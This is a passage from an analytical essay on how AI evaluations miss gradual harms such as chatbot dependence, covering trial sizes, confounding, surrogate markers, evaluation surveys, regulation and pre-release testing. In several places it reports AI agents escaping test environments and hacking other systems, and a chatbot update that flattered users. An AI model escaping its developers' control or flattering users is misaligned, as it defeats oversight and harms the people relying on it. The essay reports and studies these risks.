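Even 11 million is too low for a gradual harm, because the calculation assumes that the chatbot does its full damage from the first day, and most of the extra cases would come later. The table uses the same yearly rates and varies only the length of the test and the latency.

| Length of test | When the extra cases appear | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
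| One year | Evenly through the year | About 430,000 |
| Two weeks | Evenly through the year | About 11 million |
| Two weeks | 1% of them in the first two weeks | About 155 million |
| Two weeks | None in the first two weeks | No number is enough |

In the last row, p₁ and p₂ are equal for as long as the test runs, so the formula divides by zero. Even a two-week trial that enrolled every adult on Earth would find no difference between the two groups.

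Drug regulators account for delayed harms by setting minimum periods of exposure. *Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline from ICH, an international body that harmonises drug rules, covers medicines taken for more than six months for non-life-threatening conditions. It calls for about 1,500 people to take the drug before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. If none of those 100 has a serious reaction, the rule of three implies that the true yearly rate is probably no higher than 3%.

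A drug programme of that size could not detect a rise from 1.0 to 1.2 per 1,000, and ICH does not expect it to find reactions rarer than one in 1,000. But it would still be running in the fifth month, when the man with the companion chatbot was in trouble. ICH chose six months because evidence showed that most drug reactions appear within the first few months, and it asks for longer studies when there is reason to suspect later ones. Nobody has comparable evidence on when chatbot harms appear, so using six months for chatbots would be a guess, though a better one than two weeks.

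### Was it the chatbot?

Even a large, long study can lead researchers to the wrong cause. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people are lonely, that half of the lonely people and a tenth of the others talk to a chatbot every night, and that the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Among the 180 nightly users, 100 are lonely, or 56%. Among the 820 others, 100 are lonely, or 12%. The users are more than four times as likely to be lonely, and a study of a million people would measure this misleading gap more precisely but wouldn't remove it.

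Drug researchers call this confounding by indication, because the reason for taking the drug also predicts the outcome. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives the example of insulin, which can look like a cause of heart attacks because doctors often prescribe it in the later stages of diabetes, when the risk is already higher. A separate error, protopathic bias, occurs when someone takes a drug for the early symptoms of a disease. If a patient takes a painkiller for chest pain and then has a heart attack, the painkiller can look like the cause, although the pain was an early symptom of the attack. Similarly, someone in early depression may turn to a chatbot weeks before a doctor diagnoses it, and the chatbot can then look like the cause.

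Following people over time helps establish the order of events but doesn't remove the problem. The result can also depend on the measure used. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, the year-long study by Folk and Dunn, chatbot use predicted later loneliness when it was measured with a single question about emotional isolation, but not when it was measured with the broader measure of social connection.

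Random assignment removes this kind of confounding at the start of a trial, but dropouts can bring bias back in. In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 people in each group, the chatbot doubles the share who come to harm, from 5% to 10%. In the chatbot group, 60% of the harmed users delete the app and ignore the final survey, while everyone else in both groups has a 20% chance of dropping out. The researchers then find 40 harmed people among the 760 who remain in the chatbot group (5.3%) and 40 among the 800 who remain in the control group (5.0%), so they miss almost all of the increase.

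The year-long survey of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues lost many of its participants. Most of these losses had an innocent explanation, since 59.5% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the site that had recruited them. But the odds of returning were about 37% lower for each standard deviation (SD) of heavier use at the start, and about 27% lower for each SD of higher wellbeing. The study therefore disproportionately lost heavy users and people with higher wellbeing, and the two losses could bias its results in different directions.

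Zhang and colleagues estimated each participant's chance of returning and used it to adjust their results. This method, the Heckman correction, can account for some of the differences between those who stay and those who leave, but not for every unmeasured factor. The FDA advises researchers to find out why each person left, since an entry such as "lost to follow-up" is of little use, and to keep following those who left because of a safety problem.

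The product may also change during a long study. Zhang and colleagues had no access to Character.AI's internal updates, so they could not tell whether its chatbots behaved the same way throughout. According to Sigerson and colleagues, companies sometimes keep improving the new version during their own long tests, so the final result reflects a whole series of changes. Freezing the product for a year would give a clearer result, but the company may no longer offer that version by then.

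### An average of zero can hide a harmed minority

Suppose a chatbot lowers wellbeing by 0.5 SD in 10% of its users and raises it by 0.056 SD in the other 90%. The average effect is 0.1 × (−0.5) + 0.9 × 0.056, which is zero to three decimal places. A trial of any size would correctly show no average effect, even though one user in ten was substantially worse off. Comparing the spread of scores would hardly help, because the standard deviation would grow by only about 1.4%.

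A harm is much easier to detect when testers know which users it affects. If they are the people who were loneliest at the start, a trial with 63 of them in each group has an 80% chance of detecting their loss. But testers rarely know this in advance, and searching for the affected group creates false alarms. A tester who checks 20 separate subgroups at the usual 5% significance level has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of finding at least one "significant" result even if there is no harm.

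*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) notes that averages can conceal a harmed subgroup and that poorly designed subgroup analysis can produce unreliable findings. One precaution is to divide the 5% false-positive risk among the 20 comparisons, leaving 0.25% for each, but every subgroup then needs almost twice as many people to keep the trial's power. Naming two or three groups before the trial requires a smaller increase. A surprising result in any other group is a good reason to run a second trial on that group.

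### Measuring on a scale

Testers can detect smaller effects by recording how lonely people are, instead of counting how many pass a threshold. For scores on a scale, the formula becomes:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

In a trial that paid ChatGPT users to give up AI, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations (SD) relative to the comparison group. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 1,570 people per group. If testers instead counted only people at least 2 SD lonelier than average, a 0.10 SD increase in loneliness would raise their share from 2.3% to 2.9%, and detecting that change would take about 11,000 people per group. Testers who compare average scores can reduce the 1,570 by also measuring everyone's loneliness at the start. If people's first and last scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first score cuts the number to about 800.

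The saving depends on the harm shifting many people a little. If the harm is severe but affects only a few people, the average can hide it, and a count of severe cases may be the better measure. The scale must also cover the particular harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that general quality-of-life scores cannot replace a detailed check for specific side effects, and a general wellbeing score could likewise miss lost sleep or fewer evenings with friends.

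### Predicting later harm from early markers

If a test cannot run long enough for the harm to appear, testers can look for an early sign of it. A surrogate index is a formula that predicts a later outcome from several early measurements. Analysts fit it to older data that contain both, then apply it to a new, short test. For a simplified example with one measurement, suppose that in older data each extra hour of nightly use in the second week goes with a 0.05 SD rise in loneliness by the sixth month. If a new version adds half an hour a night, the predicted rise is 0.025 SD.

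*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind the method. The product must be the only explanation for differences between the groups in the short test, which random assignment ensures. The early markers must capture the product's whole effect on the later outcome. The link between markers and outcome must also be the same in the older data as in the new test.

The second assumption is weak for chatbots. In the three-week trial of sycophancy, people who used the flattering version spent as much time with others as before but enjoyed it less, so an index based on hours spent with friends would have predicted no harm. A permanent change to a product also keeps affecting people after the short test ends, in ways the early markers may not reflect.

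The third assumption can fail because companies act on the markers. In an example from Sigerson and colleagues, people who return on day seven usually stay for months, so a company sends everyone a notification every seven days. More people then return on day seven without becoming more likely to stay.

Evidence from online platforms suggests that short-term data can predict long-term results fairly well for ordinary business decisions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared 14-day predictions with measured 63-day results in 200 A/B tests at Netflix. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. But a team relying on the predictions would have approved only 65% to 79% of the changes that the 63-day results supported. Overall agreement can be higher because it also counts tests in which neither method detected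 an effect. The tests concerned Netflix's own long-term metric, and 63 days is less than half of the five months in the companion case.

Most participants in the workshop also thought that effects rarely switch from good to bad over time, and that reversals are overrepresented in published research because they make interesting papers. But they named content quality as an area where reversals are more common. For a randomly chosen group of users, Facebook stopped demoting clickbait and low-quality advertising pages in its ranking system. After a month those users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it demoted "trashy" videos. Watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but higher than the comparison group's after three months.

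Flattery and constant comfort appeal immediately, as clickbait does, so these exceptions may be a better guide to chatbots than the general rule. This is only an analogy, and the platforms measured activity, not wellbeing. As Sigerson and colleagues conclude, a company can find out whether its early markers work only by running at least a few experiments long enough to observe the later outcome.

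### Enrolling people at higher risk

A trial needs fewer people if the harm is more common among them. Suppose high-risk people are admitted to hospital ten times as often, and the chatbot raises their admissions by the same fifth, from 10 to 12 per 1,000 people a year. The trial then needs about 43,000 people per group instead of 430,000. Similarly, a test that samples conversations needs fewer of them if it focuses on topics where the harm is more common. Sharma and colleagues found at least moderate potential for distorted beliefs, values or actions in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those on software development.

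This approach assumes that testers know who is at risk. If the harm falls on other people, the trial will miss it. The results also don't show how common the harm is among all users. Deliberately exposing vulnerable people to a suspected harm is acceptable only with safeguards, such as consent that names the suspected harm, regular contact with a clinician, and an independent board that can stop the trial. These safeguards may prevent some of the harm, making the product look safer than it is in ordinary use.

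### Pooling trials of different products

Researchers can also combine several small trials, but simply adding up the numbers can reverse the result. The invented trials below show how.

| | Harmed with a chatbot | Harmed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Trial of lonely people | 30 of 100 (30%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| Trial of the general public | 18 of 300 (6%) | 4 of 100 (4%) |
| Both added together | 48 of 400 (12%) | 64 of 400 (16%) |

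The chatbot did harm in both trials, yet it looks protective when the results are pooled, because most of the people without a chatbot came from the lonely group. This is Simpson's paradox, and Hammad and colleagues warn that crude pooling of drug trials can cause it. Comparing people within each trial first and then combining the differences avoids the problem.

Pooling also assumes that the trials measured similar things in similar people, and that the products do harm in a similar way. If one manipulative companion were pooled with nine harmless ones, its harm would barely show in the average. When trials disagree substantially, the FDA recommends reporting the range of results. It also cautions that adding up the time people spent on a product works only if the risk stays constant. The risk of a gradual harm changes with time. If 26 people each use a chatbot for two weeks, their use adds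 up to a year, but the test can't detect a harm that takes more than two weeks to appear.

### When a small test finds nothing

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), the 21-day trial that compared a companion chatbot with word games, had 183 participants. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports no overall effect on loneliness. A trial with about 91 people in each group and one comparison of final scores has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.41 SD, but only about a 10% chance of detecting one of 0.10 SD. Adjusting for starting scores would improve those odds, but an effect of 0.10 SD would still not be easy to detect. Without that adjustment, a measured difference must be at least 0.29 SD to be statistically significant, so a trial of this size that detected a true effect of 0.10 SD would report it as at least 2.9 times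 its real size.

Halsey (2025) reminds biologists in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that a statistically nonsignificant result is not evidence of no effect. One alternative Halsey recommends is an equivalence test, in which researchers decide beforehand on the smallest effect that would matter and conclude that there is no meaningful effect only if the margin of error excludes anything larger. If the smallest effect that would matter is 0.1 SD, the test needs about 1,700 people per group. If a trial with 91 per group found identical averages, its margin of error would still run from 0.29 SD worse to 0.29 SD better. Such a result gives little reason to call a chatbot safe or to claim that it does hidden harm.

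## Why do evaluations concentrate on spectacular failures?

Developers and independent testers rarely run studies large and long enough to detect a gradual harm. Several research teams have counted what gets tested instead and found that most evaluations examine what a model produces, while few examine what happens to its users. These counts give weaker support to the complaint that evaluators think only about catastrophes.

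### What do evaluations cover?

In an early count from Google DeepMind, *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, Weidinger and Isaac (2023) sorted safety evaluations by whether they examined a model's capabilities, its interaction with people, or its effects on wider systems such as labour markets. Capabilities accounted for 85.6% of evaluations, human interaction for 9.1% and wider systems for 5.3%. The underlying survey, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), included the evaluations its contributors knew of by 10 October 2023, so it may have missed others.

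*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives different figures for December 2023, with under 6% of evaluations covering human interaction and under 10% covering broader context. It cites the peer-reviewed version of the survey, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024). The two smaller shares seem to be swapped between the versions, so their exact sizes are uncertain, but in both versions about 85% of evaluations tested the model alone.

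Newer surveys find a similar pattern. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard test sets for comparing models. Of these, 170 tested only risks their designers had defined in advance, usually with fixed prompts, and two looked for wholly unforeseen behaviour. The main or only result in 166 of the benchmarks was a pass or fail rate.

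Longer tests and tests with human participants do not necessarily catch harms from systems that work as designed. According to *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024), evaluations that span several turns or involve people tend to assume a malicious user. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) adds that the people involved usually act as raters. For example, Google had experts judge Gemini's answers to 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, but did not measure any change in the experts themselves.

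Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, scored 186 reports that developers published with their models on how much detail they gave about seven social topics, from bias to energy use. Sensitive content, such as hate speech, received the most consistent attention. The topics did not include a model's effects on its users' trust or relationships, because the study covered only properties that developers can often assess without knowing how people will use a model. That limit is reasonable, but it means that even a survey of neglected social impacts could not show whether developers test for emotional reliance.

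Research papers show the same gap. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six universities, published from January 2020 to March 2025. They found six corporate and sixteen academic papers on behavioural topics such as sycophancy and persuasion, but none on addiction or forming relationships with AI. They could have missed some relevant work because they searched only titles and abstracts, and their keywords included "addictive" but not "reliance" or "companionship". Their search also ended before most of the trials described earlier appeared.

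One count of benchmark questions suggests that evaluators are not preoccupied with catastrophe. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to match 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks to the abilities and tendencies listed in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned invented facts and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research on its own.

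But the six benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning and bias. Prandi and colleagues did not count the specialised tests of dangerous abilities that developers run before a release. Those tests may contain few questions, but they have unusual influence over whether a model is released, as OpenAI's blocking evaluations did in April 2025. Most tests therefore concentrate on bad outputs of any sort, and the tests most likely to stop a launch concentrate on severe ones.

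Evaluations are expanding beyond spectacular failures. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) rates models on their likely effects on people's physical, psychological and social lives, including mental health and a sense of agency. The scale runs from harm to support for flourishing. Because the ratings are based on the model's behaviour, someone would still have to check them against what happens to real users.

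### What do companies tell their investors?

Companies listed in the United States must tell investors in their filings about material risks, which are those a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* used these filings to examine which AI harms companies acknowledge. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents and 18,229 filings. For the 1,901 incidents where a company involved had filed both before and after, they checked whether it had disclosed that type of risk, either in advance or in its next filing.

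Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of the incidents classed as system failures, but for only 2% of those classed as social system harms. To test whether the number of risks each company lists could explain this gap, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents. With the types shuffled, companies would have disclosed the risk in advance for 29% of social system harms, compared with the actual 1%.

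The categories in these results do not match the distinction between malfunctions and intended-behaviour harms. "System failures" include attacks on AI systems as well as errors. "Social system harms" cover disinformation, surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem and the concentration of power. Disinformation campaigns are usually misuse, but some of the other harms come from intended behaviour. For example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish media by 60–80%, which would be an intended-behaviour harm if the algorithms ranked pages as Google meant them to.

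Of the study's 24 risk types, the closest to chatbot dependence is overreliance and unsafe use, which falls between those two categories in a middle group with privacy, discrimination, toxic content and employment. For each type in this group, companies had not disclosed the risk in 55–64% of incidents. Tesla warned investors about its driver-assistance systems, while Alphabet, Meta and Snap mostly did not disclose the risks of their chatbots. The share of the group's incidents involving undisclosed risks fell from 76% before 2024 to 30% since, so companies can start acknowledging a neglected harm fairly quickly.

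The study also excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which had more recorded incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Filings don't reliably show what a company tests, because it may warn investors about a risk it never measures or omit one it measures but considers too small to mention.

The researchers' explanation still helps us understand evaluations. They suggest that companies include a harm in their filings once somebody can make them pay for it. People who suffer discrimination can complain or sue, but no particular person can claim compensation for damage to public debate. The man with the companion chatbot is identifiable, but he would struggle to prove that it caused him to lose his friends.

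### Vivid events and slow trajectories

The Trajectory Neglect Thesis, which Li and colleagues proposed in October 2026, holds that people underestimate harms that depend on a history of use when they prioritize vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents. Li and colleagues trace the problem to salience, attribution and measurement.

Spectacular dangers catch attention more easily than gradual ones. Most people can picture an engineered pandemic, and a reporter can print a chatbot's instructions for making a poison. A user's slow loss of confidence in their own judgement provides no comparable image or text.

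Gradual harms are harder to attribute to an AI system than spectacular failures are. Heavy use of an assistant can be a cause of someone's isolation, a response to it, or both, but when a system gives a user instructions for making a poison, there is no doubt which system wrote them. A manager can also assign a reproducible bad answer to a team and check later whether the team has fixed it.

Kasirzadeh (2024) draws a philosophical version of this contrast in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. On the conventional view, AI threatens humanity through a decisive event, such as the action of a superintelligent system. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who reserves "catastrophe" for a single event and excludes a combination of events "that is bad in sum". On the accumulative view, smaller social and ethical harms build up until they cross a critical threshold. One man's lost friendships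 are not an existential risk, but the comparison applies to the method of searching, because people who look for a decisive event will overlook harm that builds up gradually.

Strauss and colleagues argue that research on alignment and evaluation grew partly out of the philosophy of existential risk, which gives great weight to unlikely but enormous disasters and treats the model itself as the source of danger. This would help explain why companies wrote thresholds for bioweapons before they wrote any for users' dependence on AI.

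Vividness explains less about what everyday testing covers. Most of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed cover familiar subjects such as bias, toxic language and attempts to get around a model's safeguards, none of which is a dramatic disaster. Li and colleagues also offer only an argument, since they did not study how evaluators choose their subjects.

They object to inferring that a system is safe for sustained use because testers found no unacceptable reply in a sample. A reviewer who approved every message from the companion chatbot would be making that inference. Their objection does not depend on the psychology being right, and they do not rank gradual harms above existential ones or assume that every change in a user is bad.

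### A single bad reply is easy to score

Ease of measurement probably explains more of the pattern. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) grades models on tests matched to the risks in the EU's code. In one test, a model fails if it walks the user through a prohibited task, even if it attaches a warning. In another, an answer counts against the model if it leaves the user more capable than general knowledge would. A grader can apply either rule to thousands of replies, and anyone who doubts a result can run the same prompt again.

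To measure dependence, a tester must first choose an outcome, a starting measurement, a period and a comparison group, and reasonable people will disagree about each choice. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that sensitive content gets attention because people know how to measure it, while the other social categories are "fairly nebulous". Reuel and colleagues interviewed only ten people, but the interviewees' answers fit the counts.

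Developers also reuse old tests. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* traces the reuse of a 2019 test for bias in the sentiment of a model's text. OpenAI adapted the analysis for GPT-3, Google DeepMind repeated it with more prompts for its Gopher model, and Google drew on the Gopher prompts to test PaLM 2 for toxic language. Each team saved time and could compare its results with earlier ones. But reusing tests doesn't help developers detect harms for which no test exists yet, and reuse is most common under tight deadlines, according to the survey.

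### Cost and release pressure

Weidinger and colleagues show that tests can differ widely in the money and computing time they require. Researchers could once run a standard language test on a laptop in a few hours. In 2022, a single run of HELM, a broad set of benchmarks from Stanford, on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones.

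A trial with people costs even more. By the earlier calculation, detecting a 0.10 standard deviation change in loneliness takes about 1,570 people per group, or 3,140 for two groups. The trial that had ChatGPT users give up AI paid participants $40 a week. At that rate, a five-month trial would cost about $2.6 million before salaries and other expenses, which a leading developer could afford but a small one could not.

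Developers pay for trials with people when they consider the danger serious. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists "human uplift trials" among the three main methods for assessing misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. Researchers give one group access to a model, give a control group none, and compare how well the groups perform. A study of dependence would need the same design, so expense alone cannot explain why companies seldom run studies of dependence.

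Time is a bigger obstacle. An uplift trial can end when the participants finish their task, but a trial of dependence may have to run longer than the model it tests stays in use, and more money would not make the harm appear sooner. Li and colleagues would match the evidence to the product, asking for more evidence about a persistent personal adviser than about a tool for one isolated task. They would also let companies try reversible safeguards while stronger evidence develops.

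### Commercial interest

Companies that profit from frequent use of their products have a reason not to look for harm it causes. Strauss and colleagues argue that the firms best placed to study deployed systems have financial and reputational reasons to play down what they find. A trial that tests whether users become dependent could show that a product harms its most loyal customers, and the results could come out in a lawsuit. Strauss and colleagues cite suits accusing Character.AI of offering "addictive-by-design" bots to teenagers.

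Interviews by Reuel and colleagues give some direct evidence that commercial interests shape testing. One developer said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another interviewee said that corporate customers worry about toxic output because it could damage their reputations. Commercial interests therefore encourage some tests and discourage others, and they favour tests for replies that people could screenshot and share.

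Environmental reporting is the clearest example of incentives affecting what developers disclose. Meta scored an average of 2.75 out of 3 for environmental detail across its models, but reporting by developers as a whole fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Difficulty cannot explain the decline, because developers already knew how to do this reporting. An interviewee said that the subject had become "touchy" and that companies did not want to look bad.

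There is less evidence on engagement. Few papers have been published, but companies may have internal research. OpenAI staff co-wrote the paper on the four-week ChatGPT trial led by Fang, and OpenAI has added emotional reliance to its safety tests. Companies clearly have an incentive to ignore harms from engagement, but nobody has measured how often they act on it.

### What the law makes reportable

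Laws can give a company a reason to test for a harm it would otherwise ignore. The table shows how far the main rules would apply to the companion case, in which an adult becomes dependent over five months.

| Rule | What it covers | Does the companion case qualify? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents at large developers | No | In force since January 2026 |
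| New York's RAISE Act | Safety frameworks and critical safety incidents at large developers | No | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | Death, serious harm to health and some other outcomes | Only if his health suffers seriously and someone links this to the system | In force for the most powerful general-purpose models |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | Manipulation or exploitation of vulnerability that is likely to cause significant harm | Only if the chatbot manipulates him or exploits a vulnerability that the law recognises | In force since February 2025 |
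| EU Digital Services Act | Risks from the design and use of very large platforms and search engines | Only if the service counts as one of these | In force |
| California's SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Yes, but with few duties towards adults | In force since January 2026 |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. The single-incident requirement excludes gradual harm even when the total is large. For example, the definition would not cover a chatbot that made a million people slightly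 lonelier.

New York's law follows California's approach. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the law will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days. Such deadlines can be applied only if someone can say when the incident happened.

The EU's definition is broader. Under the AI Act, a serious incident can involve one person, and an AI system can cause it indirectly. The code of practice, which helps developers of general-purpose models comply, specifies that harm to health includes mental health. A breakdown after months of conversation could therefore qualify, although a user's slow withdrawal from friends probably would not. *Whose Risks Count?* points out that providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

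The code is narrower about what developers must test, with four risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation comes closest to the behaviour discussed here, but the code covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers. Prandi and colleagues list nine tendencies that developers should consider under the code, including discrimination, lawlessness and invented facts. The list doesn't name flattery or encouraging dependence, although "misalignment with human intent or values" might cover both.

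Enforcement has also followed dramatic events. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

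Professional guidance reflects similar priorities. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) give precedence to a safety standard meant for settings where the main aim is to protect human life and physical integrity. They also urge organisations to look beyond a system's intended use to its foreseeable misuse. This advice is sound, but a system can also cause harm when it is used as intended.

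These laws cannot have created the pattern in evaluations, because the 2023 survey found it more than two years before SB 53 took effect. The laws may prolong it, though, because a compliance team with limited time will start with the tests that a regulator can demand.

### Rules that reach design and ordinary use

Other rules create legal duties that do not begin with an incident. The AI Act bans systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability, in ways that are likely to cause significant harm. According to an introductory recital, such harm may accumulate over time. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only to manipulation or exploitation, so it would not cover a polite, truthful chatbot that suggests calling a friend.

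The Digital Services Act goes further by covering design itself. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess every year the risks that their design and use pose to physical and mental wellbeing, among other things. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the law. It cited infinite scrolling, autoplay and push notifications, and did not have to identify a harmful video. TikTok can contest the finding before any final decision, and fines can be up to 6% of worldwide turnover. A chatbot company has these duties only if its service counts as a platform or search engine that large.

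California's SB 243 regulates companion chatbots. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must tell users that they are talking to a machine if they might reasonably think otherwise. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also suggest a break at least every three hours. From July 2027, operators must report each year on how often they refer users to crisis services. Legislators dropped the provision that most directly addressed gradual harm, which would have restricted rewarding users at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged. For adults who are not in crisis, the law requires little more than telling them that they are talking to a machine.

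The US Federal Trade Commission can act under its general consumer protection powers. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test for and monitor harm to children and teenagers from companion chatbots, and how they make money from engagement. In a more recent and broader inquiry, the agency sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). The 2025 orders covered ordinary use, but neither inquiry sets a standard that a product must meet.

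American courts have also begun to examine addictive design. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Her lawyers focused on how the companies had built the products rather than on particular posts, because federal law largely shields platforms from liability for what users publish. Many families and school districts have brought similar claims. The verdict does not bind other courts, and a finding about two social media platforms is not evidence that chatbots are addictive, but it gives companies a financial reason to find out whether they are.

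### The case for putting catastrophe first

The most important reason to give priority to severe failures is that nobody can undo them. Suppose a model creates a one in 10,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills 50 million people. The expected loss is 5,000 deaths a year, but in most years nothing would happen, and the first clear evidence of the danger would be the pandemic itself. The hypothetical chatbot in the previous section, which caused 20,000 extra hospital admissions a year among 100 million users, would do its damage steadily, so researchers might notice after a year or two and the company could then change the product.

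This argument depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. A sceptic could make the expected loss almost vanish by choosing a smaller one, but the true probability could also be larger. When underestimating it would cause permanent harm, it is sensible to investigate more before a release.

Tests for severe risks also find real dangers. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, the test revealed a dangerous ability cheaply and without harming anyone, whereas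 no test of similar length and cost could measure how dependence grows over five months.

A developer with two weeks before a launch may therefore be right to spend them on cyberattacks and bioweapons, because those are the dangers that two weeks of testing can reveal. There is also little of this testing to spare. The public benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues examined did not test for loss of control at all, and the 2023 survey found too few evaluations of hazardous information, as well as of harm to human autonomy.

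The last part of the case is that companies can correct gradual harms after release. OpenAI, for example, removed its flattering update within days. Loneliness fell slightly among ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks, and the Norwegian doctors showed no lasting loss of skill after they stopped using their detection tool. Weidinger and colleagues describe a successful correction in medicine, where reports from doctors and patients helped reveal inflammation of the heart muscle after COVID-19 vaccination. Health authorities then issued a warning and adjusted the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

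### Which harms can users undo?

Correcting a product does not repair the damage it has already done, and a death by suicide is as final for one person as any catastrophe. A company can retrain a chatbot that encouraged someone to leave a job or a marriage, but the employer or spouse may not take that person back. If a doctor who has come to rely on AI misses a growth when working without it, the patient may develop cancer even if the doctor later regains the skill. Students who let a chatbot do their mathematics can relearn it, but perhaps not before an exam that decides where they study.

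Age also matters, because no remedy can give someone another childhood. The plaintiff in Los Angeles started using YouTube at six and was twenty at the time of the trial. Damages can compensate her, and design changes may protect younger children.

Correction also depends on someone noticing the harm. The heart inflammation followed soon after an injection with a known date, which made a link easier to suspect. A user who drifts away from friends over five months may never think to report it. Weidinger and colleagues add that finding a risk before release allows cheaper and more comprehensive remedies.

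Testing for some gradual harms can therefore wait until after release. One example is a small rise in loneliness that fades when people stop using the product, provided that somebody is measuring loneliness. Waiting is not reasonable when a gradual harm ends a life, closes off an opportunity or falls on someone who never used the product. Severity and reversibility are better criteria for choosing what to test before release than whether a harm happens all at once.

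## Can tests before release be made to find gradual harms?

A gradual harm that users cannot undo deserves a test before release, but few developers will delay a model for five months to run one. Researchers and companies have instead proposed making test conversations longer, having a second model play the user, studying people for a single sitting, or giving the product to a limited group first.

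### Longer and linked conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The chatbot might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that breaks the company's rules. Only a test that includes similarly long conversations can find this failure.

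OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports on tests of this kind. OpenAI designed conversations in which a danger becomes clear only over time, then measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. After OpenAI changed the model's training, safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. Whatever the rates were, the earlier model must have failed at least a third of these deliberately difficult suicide and self-harm cases.

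A warning sign and the request that makes it matter can also appear in different conversations. Suppose a user writes on Monday that a former colleague ruined his life, and on Thursday, in a new chat, asks when a certain office closes. OpenAI created "safety summaries" for such cases. These are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, written by a specially trained model, that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

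In tests that spanned several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with the summaries and those written without them.

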